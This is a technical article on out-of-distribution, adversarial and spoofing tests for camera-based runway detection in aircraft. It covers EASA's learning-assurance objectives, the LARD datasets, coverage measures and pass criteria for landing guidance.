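# Out-of-distribution, adversarial and sensor-spoofing tests for machine-learning perception in aircraft

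## Airborne perception models and the robustness tests regulators ask for

A perception model on an aircraft is a neural network that turns camera images into information a pilot or autopilot can act on, such as the position of the runway, the sideways distance to a taxiway centreline, or a warning that another aircraft is in view. Engineers collect and label images, then use a training procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing the rules for recognising a runway themselves. The trained network often performs very well, but nobody can check it line by line against a written requirement, which is the kind of check aviation authorities have relied on for decades to approve software.

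Robustness tests supply part of the missing evidence. Testers give the model images unlike its training images, images designed to mislead it, and data from sensors deceived by false signals, then measure how much its performance drops.

Developers are pursuing three main uses for machine-learning perception in aircraft. Vision-based landing systems estimate the aircraft's position relative to the runway from camera images, which is useful at airfields without radio landing beacons and as a cross-check on satellite navigation. In taxi guidance, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the painted centreline and its heading error, and an automatic controller uses these estimates to steer it back. Traffic detection systems find other aircraft in the sky, which pilots otherwise do by eye.

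In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, a guidance document for machine-learning applications. Its annexes cover a visual landing guidance system that EASA studied with Daedalean and an auto-taxi system that it studied with Boeing. In the slide set *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists visual landing and visual traffic detection among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

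### From camera image to guidance

Most of the public evidence concerns landing, so we follow one landing system from end to end below. The design is generic and does not belong to any particular company.

A neural detector finds the runway in an image from a forward-looking camera and marks its four corners, which are the ends of the near and far thresholds. Some designs use two networks, one to draw a box around the runway and another to locate the corners in an enlarged crop of that box.

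Ordinary software then looks up the surveyed ground positions of the same four corners in a database. It now has four pairs, each made of a point in the image and a point on the ground, and from them it solves the perspective-n-point problem (PnP): find the camera position and orientation from which these ground points would land on these image points. Call the ground points X₁ to X₄, the detected image points u₁ to u₄, and the camera's projection π. The software looks for the rotation R and translation t that make this sum as small as possible:

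Σ ‖uᵢ − π(R·Xᵢ + t)‖²

The camera's position on the ground map is then −Rᵀt. Three corners would leave up to four candidate positions, and the fourth normally identifies the correct one.

Guidance software compares the aircraft's position with the intended approach path, usually a descent of about 3 degrees along the extended runway centreline. It shows the pilot, or sends the autopilot, how far the aircraft is to the left or right of that path and how far above or below it.

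The detector is the only learned model in this chain, but every later step depends on the corners it outputs. PnP uses only geometry, so it cannot distinguish a runway from anything else of the same shape. If the detector accurately marks the four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, PnP fits them as well as it would fit the correct ones, and the estimated position is off by the distance between the two runways.

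How hard the detector's job is depends a great deal on how large the runway appears. For a simple camera, similar triangles give the answer:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × true width / distance

The focal length in pixels depends on both the lens and the sensor. A camera whose images are 2,000 pixels wide and cover about 53 degrees has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. In such an image, a runway 45 metres wide seen from 3,000 metres spans 2,000 × 45 / 3,000 = 30 pixels.

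Solving the same formula for distance shows the effect of a small detection error. If the detector places the corners 29 pixels apart instead of 30, the calculated distance is about 3,100 metres, which is 100 metres too far. At 1,000 metres the runway spans 90 pixels and a one-pixel error changes the distance by only about 11 metres, because the error per pixel grows with the square of the distance. PnP uses all four corners, so its errors will not match these figures exactly, but they follow the same trend. Traffic detection is affected more, because a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan covers fewer than seven pixels at 3,000 metres, which leaves hardly any shape to recognise.

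### The ODD, the training distribution and the model's scope

A tester has to distinguish between the conditions the designer promised the model would handle, the data it learned from, and the inputs it handles correctly. People who discuss robustness often confuse the three.

The developer of a machine-learning component documents its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which it is designed to work, such as distance, approach angle, daylight and weather. EASA applies the term to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the model, and uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the system as a whole. EASA's ODD covers the range of each condition, how values are distributed within that range, and how the ranges depend on one another. For example, the maximum acceptable crosswind might decrease as visibility falls.

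In-distribution data is statistically similar to the data the model was trained on, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different distribution. EASA adds that data collected at another time, under other conditions or in another environment is likely to count as OOD. On that reading, almost any aircraft in service will eventually encounter OOD data.

Model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is actually correct. Designers do not choose this set, no document lists it, and testers can only sample it.

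A hypothetical detector shows how the three differ. Its ODD covers daylight approaches in clear weather, haze and light snow. Its training set contains thousands of clear and hazy approaches to dark asphalt runways, many with roads nearby. The set also contains a batch of dusk images that happened to come with the data, but no images of snow.

| Image | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Output correct? |
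|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon approach, dark asphalt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hazy approach; the detector marks a straight road beside the runway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Light snow on the grass, runway swept clean | Yes | No | Yes |
| Light snow over the markings and edges | Yes | No | No |
| Dusk approach after the ODD's daylight limit | No | Yes | Yes |

The swept runway is OOD, but the model handles it because the sharp dark strip it learned to find is still there and may even stand out better. The road in the haze is a failure on a familiar kind of image. Such failures can occur because training lowers the average error over the whole set, which can still leave large errors on individual images. A good result on OOD images therefore shows that the model's scope extends beyond the training data in the directions tested, but the model can still fail on images like those it was trained on. A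 runtime monitor (a component that watches the model in operation) that works by flagging unfamiliar images would reject the swept runway, which the model handles correctly, and accept the road, which it gets wrong.

EASA has terms for inputs at the border of the ODD. An "outlier" lies outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. A "novelty" lies inside every listed range, but a fuller description of the ODD would have excluded it. For example, if the developer lists distance, angle, light and weather but not surface colour, a new runway of pale concrete falls within the ODD as written. Because the list is incomplete, even extensive testing along the listed parameters may not expose the problem.

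### Bad weather, deception and false signals

Fog, a low sun behind the runway threshold, raindrops on the lens and half-melted snow all make images hard to interpret without anyone intending it. A tester can estimate how often these conditions occur on real approaches, sample them, and calculate an approximate failure rate.

An attacker can deceive a perception model by altering what the camera sees, so that the camera records the scene faithfully but the model misinterprets it. EASA calls this an "evasion" attack and gives an example from landing, in which somebody projects images onto a runway and a visual landing assistant alerts the pilot to an object that is not there. Such attacks do not occur at a fixed rate, and because the attacker chooses the worst case, a failure rate over ordinary images does not measure how often they would succeed. The useful measurement is how much an attacker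 must know and change to produce a given error.

Sensor spoofing introduces false data earlier, at the sensor. A satellite-navigation receiver, for example, may accept signals from a transmitter that imitates the satellites, and every later step can then work as designed on wrong data. This can disrupt the landing system even if the camera model is untouched. Many designs would use the satellite position to choose which runway to look up in the database or to cross-check the camera's estimate, so a false position can lead the system to discard a correct estimate. Tests of the neural network alone will not detect this problem.

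Out-of-distribution, adversarial and spoofing tests need to be distinguished because results from one kind do not carry over to another. A model that handles all the fog in the test set may still fail on a small printed pattern, and resistance to such patterns does not protect a nearby receiver from spoofed signals.

### Stability and robustness under EASA's Issue 02

Developers of conventional software trace each requirement to code and each piece of code back to a requirement. This does not work for a trained network, so EASA proposes "learning assurance" for the parts that depend on data. Developers show, through planned and systematic work, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough, generalises to new data and is robust.

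The Concept Paper breaks this into numbered objectives, and under many of them EASA describes "anticipated means of compliance", the sort of evidence it expects to accept. In Objective LM-13 itself, EASA only calls on the applicant to verify robustness in adverse conditions and document the work. It includes OOD and adversarial tests in the anticipated means of compliance for that objective.

Objective LM-12 concerns the stability of the trained model. EASA defines stability with a formula in which f is the model, x an input and x′ a slightly changed copy of it:

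‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

If the input changes by less than δ, the output must change by less than ε. EASA is referring to changes expected in operation, especially sensor noise. The check should cover the whole ODD, including ordinary inputs, edge cases (rare on one ODD parameter), corner cases (rare on two or more at once) and "singular points", where the function stops behaving smoothly. EASA sets no values for δ or ε, so the developer has to justify them, and can use the landing geometry to do so. If noise can shift the apparent width of the runway by one pixel at 3,000 metres, the estimated position moves by about 100 metres, and the developer can check whether the safety assessment allows an error that large.

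Stability is a modest property. A detector that marks the road beside the runway in every noisy copy of an image is perfectly stable, and wrong every time. Most detectors also break the formula somewhere, since they report a runway only when an internal confidence score passes a threshold, and close to the threshold a tiny change turns "runway" into "nothing found". A sensible stability report would locate those places and say what the rest of the system does when the runway blinks out for a few frames. (A separate objective, LM-11, concerns the stability of the learning algorithm: whether retraining on slightly different data yields roughly the same model.)

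LM-13 goes further and covers robustness in adverse conditions. Its anticipated means of compliance start with test cases inside the ODD, again including singular points and edge or corner cases, and EASA mentions snow and fog as examples for computer vision. They also include OOD test cases and "adversarial" ones. EASA puts that word in quotation marks and uses it loosely, for cases that do not derive from the requirements but may affect the expected behaviour. Researchers usually use it more narrowly, for inputs optimised to make the model fail. An applicant could therefore meet EASA's definition with a set of unusual images, without testing any optimised inputs.

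EASA does point towards the narrower meaning when it discusses formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model's output stays within bounds for every input in some region. It considers them promising but says that in the current state of research they seem limited to local evaluations, that is, to small regions around particular inputs. A proof about one photograph with slight noise does not extend to the next photograph. EASA also suggests using optimisation tools such as mixed-integer linear programming to search, as an adversary would, for inputs that break the model, and then adding those inputs to the training data. Retraining produces a different model, so earlier results no longer strictly describe it, and the attack images used in training can no longer serve as unseen test data.

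Neither LM-12 nor LM-13 specifies a number of test cases or a pass mark. EASA expected to refine the anticipated means of compliance for robustness using results from MLEAP, an EU research project on approving machine-learning applications.

Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete. One anticipated means is to evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters, which takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. If the ODD has ten parameters, each divided into five bands, there are 5¹⁰ full combinations, or nearly ten million. There are only 45 pairs of parameters, each with 25 combinations of bands, which makes 1,125 cells. The tester can fill them all, and can catch a failure that occurs only when low sun and a wet surface are both present.

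A complete set of pairs can still miss a failure that needs low sun, a wet surface and a steep approach together. Because a single image fills one cell for each of the 45 pairs, a few dozen carefully chosen images could cover all 1,125 cells. A single image in a cell is too little to measure performance there, and EASA does not say how many images a cell needs. Some cells will be impossible to fill because ODD parameters depend on one another, and the developer has to explain those.

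Engineers convert the trained model into an inference model that runs on the aircraft's own computer, often with simpler arithmetic. Conversion can shift the outputs slightly, which matters most near a threshold. EASA therefore has the applicant verify that conversion has not damaged the model's properties (IMP-06), measure performance again on the test data (IMP-08), and repeat the stability (IMP-09) and robustness (IMP-10) checks. Later tests, under IMP-11, should run the model on the target hardware with the real sensors connected.

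The anticipated means of compliance for IMP-10, which covers the inference model, include edge and corner cases and OOD cases, but not the adversarial cases listed under LM-13 for the trained model. EASA's definition of robustness in adverse conditions includes adversarial cases without distinguishing between the two models, so the omission may be an oversight. Testers still have reason to repeat the attacks on the converted model, because an image optimised against the trained model may work better, worse or not at all after conversion, and they can only find out by testing.

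Issue 02 also limits how much can depend on a learned model. Aviation assigns each hardware or software item a development assurance level from A, for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E. Initially, EASA will not accept any AI/ML constituent with items at level A or B, citing limited operational experience as a reason. A landing aid that a pilot can check against the view outside might fit within that limit, but a system that lands unaided in fog, with nothing independent to catch a wrong position, almost certainly would not.

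### Information security for machine learning

An attack on a perception model is both a safety and a security problem, and Issue 02 covers the security side in three further objectives. The applicant must identify information-security risks that affect safety, including those specific to the use of machine learning (IS-01), document how it will reduce them (IS-02), and show that the countermeasures work (IS-03).

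Under IS-01, EASA describes three types of attack. Evasion alters the inputs of a finished model, as in the runway projection. Poisoning alters data so that the model learns the behaviour the attacker wants. In an "oracle" attack, the attacker sends the model chosen inputs and studies the outputs, which may reveal enough to build one of the other attacks or to copy the model. EASA links evasion to the adversarial tests of LM-13, so one set of tests can support both the robustness case and the security case.

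The list of attacks does not include falsified satellite or radio-beacon signals. Evasion comes closest because the attacker changes the model's input, but it is defined by small perturbations that cause large changes in the output. A spoofed position can be far from the true one and need not exploit any weakness in the model. Spoofing fits better under EASA's ordinary airworthiness rules on unauthorised electronic interaction with aircraft systems. The risk is that the team testing the neural network and the team assessing the receiver each assume the other has covered the case where a false position corrupts the vision system's cross-check.

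EASA writes that no commonly recognised protection against attacks has proved effective in all cases, and that a machine-learning system's initial protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. It wants such systems to fail "safely and securely" when a new kind of attack arrives, which shifts some of the burden from the model to the system around it. An adversarial test from the year of approval covers only the attacks known that year, so the design also has to survive later ones.

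### Which rules were in force in late 2026

These objectives are not law. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA may refer to the material in a Certification Review Item, the document in which the agency and an applicant settle a question that existing rules do not cover. The objectives then become close to requirements for that applicant.

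The binding rules are older and more general. EU certification rules already require a safety assessment of aircraft systems, whatever technology they contain. EASA has amended its specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft to include information-security threats, and two EU regulations on information security, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, apply to approved aviation organisations. None of these rules specifically requires an OOD test on a runway detector. An applicant with a learned model must show compliance with the general requirements, and Issue 02 is the best public indication of what EASA will accept as proof.

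EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a rulemaking task that starts from Issue 02 and moves from a general framework to individual areas of aviation. The first product, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act applies to aviation through an article that amends the basic aviation regulation.

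*Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry, includes EASA's own account of the proposal. The agency intends to limit the criticality of AI systems at first and to prohibit safety-related systems from learning in operation. Updates would go through a controlled change process. The ban on learning helps testers because a model that kept learning in service would no longer be the one tested before approval.

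The general framework has no effect on a landing system until a second proposal ties it to existing aviation regulations. That proposal had not yet been issued when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported on the project in September 2026. Public comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Issue 02 covers only systems that assist a person or work under a person's full oversight, so it excludes an aircraft that lands itself with nobody supervising, which the new draft covers. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed" in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific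 aviation authorities.

Industry is also writing its own standard. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and its American partner, SAE International, have run a joint committee on AI since 2019. The committee's main document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development and calls it the first international standard of its kind.

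The standard's publication date keeps slipping. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). By late October 2026 the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December, and there was no sign of publication by early December. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027. Even once published, the standard would be voluntary until a regulator recognises it as a way to show compliance, though in aviation that recognition often makes a standard hard to avoid.

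The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work, but has nothing comparable to EASA's numbered objectives on stability or OOD testing. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as still developing guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report that is not FAA policy, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, which suggests that the existing ones are inadequate. For now, an American applicant has to negotiate the evidence for a learned model largely case by case, and can cite EASA's objectives as a reference.

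Probably no airborne perception model has been certified, at least for the three uses described here, though the public record does not settle it. EASA says it has only partially applied its guidelines to the use cases in Issue 02, which include the Daedalean landing system and the Boeing taxi system. In the conference paper of September 2026, EASA wrote that AI was "being explored" for assistance to aircrew, and it named no approved product. If a neural network had been approved to guide an airliner to a runway from camera images, EASA would have had strong reason to mention it to an audience of regulators. A small approval for a single aircraft type, or for an advisory display with little safety credit, could have passed without much notice.

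## Defining the operating conditions, the pass criterion and the held-out test set

Before running any robustness test, the tester needs a written statement of the conditions the landing function covers, a limit on its error, and a set of images its developers have never used. Most of the public work on these questions uses LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of runway images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) released it because they knew of no public images of runways seen from an approaching aircraft. Its training set holds 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, rendered with Google Earth Studio, an animation tool built on satellite imagery.

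### From an approach cone to properties of an image

Engineers specify a landing in distances, angles and weather, but a detector receives only pixels, so someone has to translate those conditions into properties of the images. EASA expects the developer to trace the model's operational design domain (ODD) back to the operating conditions for the whole system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA prescribes no tools or methods for doing so.

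Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, worked through the translation for LARD. They start from a "generic landing approach cone", which sets ranges for six quantities. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles (148 to 5,556 metres) from the aiming point, a spot between two painted marks 300 metres beyond the runway threshold. The line from that point to the aircraft rises at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the centreline. Roll and yaw stay within 10 degrees either way, and pitch lies between 8 degrees nose-down and level. At the far end, these limits allow the aircraft to be 213 to 369 metres high and up to 389 metres to either side of the centreline.

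Cappi and colleagues then narrowed the domain. The runway must be fully visible and have a "piano", the row of painted stripes at the threshold. The aircraft may be inside the cone of only one runway, because a detector alone cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use. They also limited the domain to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. This limit became obsolete when they added Microsoft Flight Simulator as an image source. Writing such a limit into the operating conditions is a sound way to handle a gap in the data, because a developer who keeps snow in the ODD without any images of snow promises performance that no one has tested.

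Read literally, the conditions conflict close to the runway. An aircraft 148 metres from the aiming point is already about 150 metres past the threshold, so the near corners are behind the camera and the runway cannot be fully visible. This hardly matters for a research dataset, but a certification reviewer would have to ask which limit applies.

The geometric part of the translation is exact. Given the aircraft's position and attitude, software projects the runway corners into the image with the same camera model that PnP uses. Repeating this across the cone gives the range of positions, sizes and slants a runway can have in the image. A tester can check any labelled image against these ranges.

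Weather has no such formula. Cappi and colleagues suggest translating it into measurable properties such as brightness and contrast, with a written justification.

For scene content, they sort the features a person might use to recognise a runway by how much each should matter. Primary features, such as the four-sided shape and the main markings, must be present. Secondary features, such as tyre marks or a control tower, may support a detection, but the detector must work without them. Tertiary features, such as the colour of the surrounding fields, should have no influence. Another list, compiled from false alarms, contains features that rule out a runway, such as cars or the central divider of a motorway. The lists translate directly into tests. For example, removing the tyre marks or turning the fields from green to brown should not change the output.

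Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that the primary features become unreliable at long range. Threshold stripes are about 1.8 metres wide, so at 3 kilometres each stripe is less than two pixels wide in the image from a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels. At that distance, a straight stretch of motorway may look much like a runway.

They also checked LARD against data-quality requirements from the draft ED-324 standard. Most runways fill between 20% and 80% of their bounding box (the upright rectangle around the runway), and most boxes are larger than 25 by 25 pixels. Few are very large, so a detector trained on LARD gets few examples from the last part of the approach. The check of representativeness is weaker because they assumed that the test set represents the ODD and compared the training set with it, which shows only that the two sets resemble each other.

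A stricter check compares the data with a distribution the developer specified in advance. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, do this separately for each parameter. They found the chi-squared test, which EASA names as a possible method, unsuitable for large datasets. The same mismatch can pass the test in a small dataset and fail it in a large one. Suppose half the images should come from the lower half of a parameter's range, and 51% do. The test statistic is 0.4 for 1,000 images, well under the usual rejection limit of 3.84, and 40 for 100,000 images, far above it.

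Stefani and colleagues prefer measures that do not grow with the number of images, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P(x) is the share of data that should fall in bin x, and Q(x) is the share that actually does. They call values of D below 0.05 excellent and treat 0.5 or more as a failure, but stress that these are rules of thumb. They assign empty bins a floor value of one in a million, because an empty bin would otherwise make D infinite. The choice of floor matters, since an empty bin that should hold 5% of the data gives a D of about 0.49 with that floor and about 0.15 with a floor of one in a thousand.

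### A third of the training images lay outside the cone

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images (64%) were inside the cone that LARD's makers had defined. They used 27 of the 32 runways, apparently leaving out five that LARD reserves for comparing synthetic with real images. They could check only position and attitude, because the dataset records no weather.

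They do not explain the stray images, but the way LARD's generator samples poses is a likely reason. Ducoffe and colleagues created poses by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each range, so some values can fall outside the range. If each of the six parameters independently stayed within its limits 93% of the time, only 0.93⁶, or about 65%, of the poses would satisfy all six. The published plots of aircraft positions show that the images span the cone, but not how many fall outside it.

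This finding complicates the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD), because an image can lie outside the ODD and still resemble the training data. An image from an aircraft rolled to 12 degrees, just beyond the limit, is outside the ODD. The full set of 12,212 images may include many like it, in which case the image is in-distribution for a detector trained on that set. Dario and colleagues deleted the 4,344 stray images before training, so the same image is much less like their detector's training data. Anyone who calls a test set OOD therefore has to specify the training set after filtering, and state separately whether the test images lie inside the ODD. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD" for inputs inside the ODD and call everything beyond it an ODD violation. Other researchers use "OOD" for both, so two papers that report error rates on OOD images may have tested quite different kinds of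 images.

Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLO network on images from inside the cone and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. Their published results imply that about a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone. The detector did only slightly worse on those, with errors on 22.4% of them compared with 19.6% of the images inside, and chance could easily produce that gap with only about 450 images outside.

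### How LARD 2.0 changed the domain and the images

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) criticise the original LARD for unrealistic landing scenarios and for omitting airports with several runways, which handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Their domain runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, which removes the conflict near the runway.

They describe the new cone as tighter, but of the angular limits only the lateral one narrowed, from 4 degrees to 3. The vertical path angle now ranges from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, pitch from 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up, and yaw up to 24 degrees. Roll is limited to 30 degrees beyond 4,500 metres, 15 degrees between 4,500 and 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees closer in. The project's conference slides, *LARD 2.0* (Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues, 2025), give the pitch range with its signs reversed, as −5 to +15 degrees.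 If nose-up is positive in both documents, an aircraft pitched 10 degrees nose-down is inside the first range but outside the one in the slides.

Bougacha and colleagues label every runway whose cone contains the aircraft. At a distance of 6,000 metres the cone extends 314 metres to each side, so an aircraft lined up with one of two parallel runways 300 metres apart is inside both cones. Both detections are then correct, and another part of the system has to choose between them.

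The images come from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. Each source places runways slightly differently, so Bougacha and colleagues corrected the corner coordinates for each one. Even after this correction, a pose just inside the cone in one source can fall just outside it in another, so they added an "Extended ODD" band for poses that exceed a normal limit but stay within twice that limit.

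A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in the band, while one also trained on runways in the band found 7,808. The second detector scored lower on the strict test, 0.63 against 0.70 in mean average precision (mAP, a standard detection score between 0 and 1), because its detections in the band counted as false alarms. Bougacha and colleagues also propose an "extended" score, calculated using whichever borderline runways give the detector its best result. That is reasonable for comparing detectors near the boundary, but the targets in a safety test must be fixed before the results are known.

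Ten random poses in each of three distance segments, for about 980 runways and five sources, would give about 147,000 images. Pagetti and colleagues list 115,259 after cleaning. The rejected images were not a random sample, since they included poses inside hillsides and runways whose markings were badly degraded in the satellite imagery. Airports in mountains are therefore probably under-represented, though aircraft still have to land there.

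Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of image sources. The one trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on those from every other source, while the one trained on all five sources had the best average. All the test images are synthetic and show clear weather, so the comparison measures transfer between renderers, not to a real camera.

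### Counting the conditions covered

The pairwise coverage that EASA anticipates is one case of a more general measure. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of valid combinations of t parameter values that appear in a set, once testers have divided continuous parameters into bins. For the six cone parameters with five bins each, the numbers are:

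| Parameters combined (t) | Groups of parameters | Combinations per group | Total cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 375 |
| 3 | 20 | 125 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 15 | 625 | 9,375 |
| 6 | 1 | 15,625 | 15,625 |

Pairwise coverage requires only the 375 cells in the top row. Each pair of parameters has 25 combinations, so at least 25 images are necessary, and a well-known arrangement called an orthogonal array reaches 100% pairwise coverage with exactly 25. For any three parameters, however, those images cover only 25 of the 125 combinations. If a detector fails only when the aircraft is far out, low and steeply banked, the test has a one-in-five chance of including that case.

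Pairwise testing became popular through its use on ordinary software. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, summarises studies in which one or two parameters caused most failures and almost none involved more than six. Even for ordinary software, NIST considers pairs insufficient and points to tests of four- to six-way combinations. Neural networks may not follow the same pattern, because a programmer writes conditions on a few variables at a time, whereas a network mixes thousands of pixel values in every layer. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) raises the possibility that object detectors are sensitive to particular combinations of properties because of their training data or structure.

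For the cone alone, the tester has little reason to stop at pairs. LARD 2.0 contains seven times as many images as the 15,625 full combinations, so a simulator can easily produce images for all of them. Full coverage becomes impractical once the tester adds sun position, visibility, runway surface and camera noise.

Large datasets can still leave most cells empty. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, measured the coverage of simulation data for a system that warns pilots of collisions. They began with 55 million cells, each a combination of bins. They merged two variables that do not describe the current encounter geometry and used the physics of climb and descent to discard combinations that could not lead to a collision, which left 76,416 cells. Their 1.97 million rows of data covered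 2,001 of these, or 2.6%, because the earlier simulations had repeated the same situations. The method also lists the empty cells, which the developer can turn into new test scenarios.

Testers should report the error rate in each cell next to the coverage figure, because a single example marks a cell as covered even if the model gets it wrong.

### Holding out whole airports

LARD has about 451 training images per runway, and many of them look alike. If a developer shuffles all the images and sets aside 20% for testing, almost every test image will show a runway that also appears in hundreds of training images. A detector that has learned to recognize one runway by the river beside it will then score well, and the test will not reveal that it fails at other airports.

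Dario and colleagues split LARD by runway for this reason. They trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation during development. The final test used 79 runways that appeared in neither set.

Splitting by airport is safer still than splitting by runway. The two directions of a strip have different names; Toulouse's runways 14R and 32L, for example, are the same strip. LARD apparently counts the directions separately, since it covers only single-runway airports but lists 32 training runways at 16 airports. A random split by runway can then put one end of a strip in the training set and the other in the validation set, with the same buildings and fields around both. LARD 2.0 assigns each whole airport to one set or the other, about half to each, which also keeps the five renderings of each pose together.

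With a proper split, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of images. Five validation runways are a small sample of the world's runways, however many images show them, and the statistical analysis has to account for that.

The test airports also become less useful if developers test on them repeatedly. Each time someone changes the model in response to a test score, the model fits those airports a little better, even though none of their images enter the training set. An independent team should therefore hold the test set, and developers should use validation data to choose settings such as the detector's confidence threshold.

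### Box overlap, position error and flight path

The usual pass criterion for a detector is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. Researchers commonly accept an IoU of 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7 because landing is safety-critical. The threshold has a large effect on the score. The LARD 2.0 detector trained only on runways inside the ODD scores 0.97 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75. It scores 0.70 on overall mAP, which is stricter.

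A high IoU does not guarantee a useful box. In designs where a second network finds the corners, the box only determines which part of the image to enlarge. A box that cuts off the nearest tenth of the runway has an IoU of 0.9 and passes, even though it leaves out two of the four corners. A box 20% too large in both directions contains the whole runway but has an IoU of 0.69 and fails. Cappi and colleagues require the box to contain the complete runway plus a margin, which is closer to what the system needs.

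Pass criteria should also distinguish a missed runway from a wrongly placed one, because the consequences differ. Dario and colleagues count both as errors and report that 20.2% of images were wrong. They also report that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. Each image contains exactly one runway, so missed runways alone should make at least 21.9% of the images wrong. The two figures presumably come from slightly different settings.

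The next level is the error in the aircraft's estimated position. In symbols, the earlier formula for the runway's width in pixels is w = f·W/d, with focal length f, true width W and distance d. Differentiating it gives the distance error for any camera and runway:

|Δd| = d² / (f · W) × |Δw|

With a focal length of 3,000 pixels and a runway 45 metres wide, f·W is 135,000. A one-pixel error in width changes the estimated distance by about 7 metres at 1 kilometre and 67 metres at 3 kilometres. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, which corresponds to a focal length of 887 pixels. In these images, a 45-metre runway 6 kilometres away is less than seven pixels wide, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by roughly 900 metres. The images can be used to test whether a detector finds a distant runway, but they are of little use for testing how accurately a better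 camera would measure its distance.

Errors across the path are much smaller. If an inertial sensor supplies the camera's orientation, misplacing the whole runway by one pixel shifts the estimated position sideways or vertically by d/f, which is 1 metre at 3 kilometres. An error in distance alone moves the estimate along the line of sight, so the aircraft still appears to be on nearly the same glide path. This error matters more for decisions that depend on distance, such as when to begin levelling off. A position criterion therefore needs separate limits for the along-track, lateral and vertical directions, and the limits should tighten as the aircraft approaches. LARD's real video frames cannot be used for such a test because they don't include the aircraft's position.

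The third criterion is how far the aircraft strays from its intended path. An autopilot smooths out errors that alternate from frame to frame, but it follows a steady 5-metre bias. *Vision-Based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation* (Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this criterion by tracking the runway through video and assessing alignment with it. Rules for automatic landing already limit deviation at touchdown. On a 45-metre runway, the outer wheels may touch down more than 21 metres from the centreline in only about one landing in a million, on average.

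How strict each limit must be depends on what happens when the function fails. Aviation safety assessments sort failure conditions by severity and set lower maximum rates for more severe ones. The usual figures for large aeroplanes are below, with illustrative landing examples. The figures for small aircraft are less demanding.

| Failure condition | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Possible landing example |
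|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | Guidance disappears in clear weather and the pilot continues by eye |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | Guidance disappears late in poor visibility and the crew breaks off the landing |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | Guidance is wrong and the crew notices only at low height |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | Guidance is wrong and nobody notices before impact |

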